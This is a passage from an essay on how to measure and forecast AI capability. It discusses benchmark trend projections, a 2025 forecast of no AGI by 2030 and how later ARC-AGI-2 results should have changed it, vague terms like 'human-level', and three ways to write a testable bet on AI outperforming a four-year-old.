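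Mertens and colleagues project that by 2030 models will complete most such text tasks to that standard 88 to 97 per cent of the time, if recent trends continue. This projection is useful for understanding office work, but it doesn't cover manual work or measure how much harm the remaining failures would do.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, combines scores from many tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Like the Rasch model, the method estimates a difficulty for each test and an ability for each AI system, so systems that took different tests can be compared on one scale. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Since September 2024 the best score has risen by about 14 points a year. At that rate it would reach about 213 at the start of 2030.

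A score of 213 would be hard to interpret. Someone could win a bet on that number without learning whether the system can run a laboratory. Michell's complaint also applies here, because nothing shows that a step from 150 to 160 is as large as a step from 160 to 170. The index is best for checking whether progress has sped up or slowed down compared with its past rate, though even that assumes the steps are roughly equal.

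Neither trend is a useful way to compare AI with a young child. A four-year-old would score zero on METR's tasks because she can't write a program. By that measure, GPT-4 was already far ahead of her in 2023, but nobody on either side of the argument would say this settles whether it was smarter than she was.

### A forecast of no AGI by 2030

In April 2025 a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website about how to do the most good, predicted that AGI would neither exist nor be imminent on January 1, 2030. The main evidence was ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of Chollet's puzzles released a few weeks earlier. People could solve them, but the writer listed many models that scored zero and said the few that scored above zero were still below 5 per cent. A chart of the GPT models' scores would be mostly flat.

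Commenters replied by citing METR's chart of doubling time horizons. The writer answered that the shape of such a chart depends on the tasks chosen. The rating of the Go program AlphaGo rose very quickly between 2014 and 2017, the writer said, but nobody took this for progress towards AGI. The writer also argued that measuring a concept like intelligence badly is worse than not measuring it, just as someone who defined happiness as the number of times a person smiles in a day would understand happiness less well than before.

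One commenter warned that models might not have learned to solve the puzzles yet, and could jump to very high scores within a generation or two. This is roughly what happened, with the best score on ARC-AGI-2 reaching 84.6 per cent in February 2026 and 92.5 per cent in July.

A test score that stays near zero is weak evidence that nothing is improving. Suppose a puzzle takes five steps and a model has to get all of them right. If it gets each step right 40 per cent of the time, it will solve about 1 puzzle in 100, because 0.4⁵ is about 0.01. At 60 per cent it solves 8 in 100, at 80 per cent it solves 33, and at 97 per cent it solves 86. If accuracy on each step improved steadily, the share of puzzles solved would stay near zero for a long time and then rise sharply.

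The writer had said in advance that ARC-AGI-2 was a low bar, meant to be cleared within a few years. The writer had also said that clearing it would show incremental progress, but that even a perfect score would not show that a system was AGI. So the high scores do not refute the forecast, and the writer would not be changing the standard after the fact by pointing this out in 2026.

But the writer had also said that low scores over several years would show slow progress, or none. If a low score would have made AGI by 2030 less likely, then a high one has to make it more likely. The probability before the result must equal the average of the probabilities afterwards, weighted by how likely each result was. Suppose the writer started with a 5 per cent chance of AGI by 2030, would have lowered it to 4 per cent if scores had stayed low, and gave high scores by mid-2026 a 30 per cent chance.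 Calling the new probability p,

0.05 = 0.7 × 0.04 + 0.3 × p

which makes p about 7 per cent. If the writer had given high scores only a 10 per cent chance, p would be 14 per cent. These figures are invented, but the writer should have raised the probability by some amount, and by more if the scores came as a surprise.

The writer should also have dropped the flat line as an argument. It had been evidence that models lacked something basic which faster progress elsewhere was concealing, but whatever they lacked no longer stopped them from solving these puzzles. The post's other reasons, such as the slow progress of robots and AI's small effect on firms' productivity, do not depend on ARC-AGI-2 and need checking separately. One of them, the writer's claim that surveyed experts put AGI closer to 50 or 100 years away than to 5 or 10, depends heavily on how AGI is worded. The 2023 survey's forecast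 fits the claim if AGI means machines that can automate every occupation, which experts put 93 years away, but they put the automation of every task only 24 years away.

The larger weakness is that the forecast has no resolution criterion. The writer wondered whether disappointed believers would in 2030 define AGI as whatever existed by then. They might, but disappointed sceptics could equally define it as something that did not yet exist. In February 2026 Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued in *Nature* that general intelligence had already arrived, and the forecast gives no reason to reject their standard.

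The smile example shows that a bad measure can mislead people who forget that it is only a measure, but that is no reason for forecasters to do without one. A loose concept may be better for thinking about what intelligence is, but a forecast that relies on one can never be proved wrong. The writer suggested a better sign of progress: AI taking over several kinds of job for which nobody can write step-by-step instructions. Listing the jobs and specifying what share of the work AI would do would have made this a forecast that could be tested. One commenter offered bets of up to $10,000 on unemployment, economic growth and energy use, which can be settled without defining AGI.

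### Naming the capability

*Taboo “human-level intelligence”*, a post on LessWrong, recommends dropping the phrase "human-level" because people differ widely in intelligence, so the phrase doesn't specify a level. It also leads people to object that a system can explain jokes but can't invent a salsa recipe, for example. Such objections are irrelevant because an AI could be dangerous without being good at everything, such as composing music.

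The comments support the post, though the commenters may not have intended that. One had always taken the phrase to mean the average human. Another took it to mean anywhere from the 10th percentile of human ability to the top, on whatever task people are discussing. A third cited a Metaculus definition so strict that a physics graduate doubted he would meet it.

One commenter suggests asking instead about "PASTA", Holden Karnofsky's term for AI that could automate scientific and technological progress. The post's author agrees with the approach but wonders whether the bar is too high. PASTA is defined by the ability that could change the world quickly, and a system could have that ability while being very bad at dealing with toddlers.

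People still disagree when a forecast names a specific capability, but it is clearer what they disagree about. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked American adults and the staff of Anthropic, which published the survey, whether AI would be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Thirty-nine per cent of the public and 91 per cent of the staff expected that it would. Both groups have some idea of what earns a Nobel prize, so most of this difference is probably about the future of AI rather than the meaning of a word. The staff may know more, or they may be too confident about their own product. A question about "human-level intelligence" would have mixed the disagreement about AI's future with others, such as what the phrase means.

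The phrase "smarter than a four-year-old" has the same fault, though the child is at least a definite comparison.

### Writing the forecast three ways

Suppose two people want to bet on whether there will be an AI smarter than a four-year-old by the end of 2030. They could settle it by any of these rules:

- **Verbal IQ.** Yes if an AI system gets a verbal IQ of at least 100 on a preschool intelligence test, using the norms for children who have just turned four.
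- **Task battery.** Yes if one system passes a fixed set of ten tasks from developmental psychology, with the same pass mark as for children.
- **Blind panel.** Yes if at least ten of fifteen child psychologists rate a system's performance above that of typical four-year-olds, without knowing which records came from the machine.

The verbal IQ rule would resolve yes today. On a generous reading it did so in 2013, when ConceptNet scored exactly 100, though a strict bettor might object that programmers had rewritten the questions for it. Today's language models could take the questions as the examiner reads them and would almost certainly pass. A developer could game the rule by training on leaked questions, or an examiner by choosing the most favourable combination of subtests, but passing is so easy that hardly anyone would bother. A pass would show that machines can answer simple questions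 in words, which nobody now disputes, so this version is useless as a forecast even though its definition is the most exact.

The task battery could cover what the verbal test leaves out, such as copying a drawing, putting a puzzle together, working out which blocks light up a box, following a story in which someone has a false belief, and learning a new game from one demonstration and playing it again the next day. If passing required matching the median child on every task, most four-year-olds would fail. A child has one chance in two on each task, so with ten unrelated tasks she would have only one chance in 1,024 of passing them all. Real abilities go together to some extent, so more children than that would pass, but still fewer than half. A better method is to try the battery on ordinary children first, as Binet and Simon did with their tasks. The bettors could then choose a pass mark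 that about half of the children reach.

No AI system has taken a battery like this, so the bet could not be settled today. If the tasks included scissors and real puzzle pieces, current systems would probably fail. If they all took place on a screen, a leading model might well pass, and the result could depend on whether it was allowed to keep notes overnight. Once the list of tasks was public, a developer could train a system on millions of similar puzzles and games, as with the Ferrari. The bettors could make this harder by having someone invent new versions of each task after the developer has handed over the finished system. A pass would then show that the system can do a known range of things about as well as a young child, including some learning. It wouldn't show how the system would handle a kind of task that wasn't on the list.

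The panel could consider those unlisted abilities, but it would be hard to keep the judges from knowing which candidate was the child, because any psychologist can tell a four-year-old's conversation from a language model's within a sentence or two. Replacing the transcripts with plain records, such as "found the rule on the third attempt", would remove the odd questions and invented games that might have impressed the judges most. Today the machine would win easily if the judges read a record of answers to spoken questions, but it would probably lose if they watched an afternoon in a playroom.

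Whoever chose the panel could also influence the result. Even if the members were chosen at random, the result would depend a good deal on luck. If 55 per cent of child psychologists would say yes and 45 per cent no, most members of a random panel of fifteen would say no about 35 per cent of the time. Requiring ten yes votes makes a doubtful yes less likely, but the bet would then resolve no even if eight or nine members said yes. The verdict would show what child psychologists are willing to call smart, which is worth knowing, though they might judge the same machine differently by 2030.

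The task battery comes closest to testing what Benson-Tilsen and his questioner were arguing about, provided that most of the tasks involve learning something new. The questioner wanted to know whether a machine with a child's abilities would soon have nearly all the abilities that matter, and a verbal IQ of 100 is not evidence either way. They would still have to agree beforehand how much the system may have practised, and Benson-Tilsen would have to accept that a machine might pass in a way he considers irrelevant.
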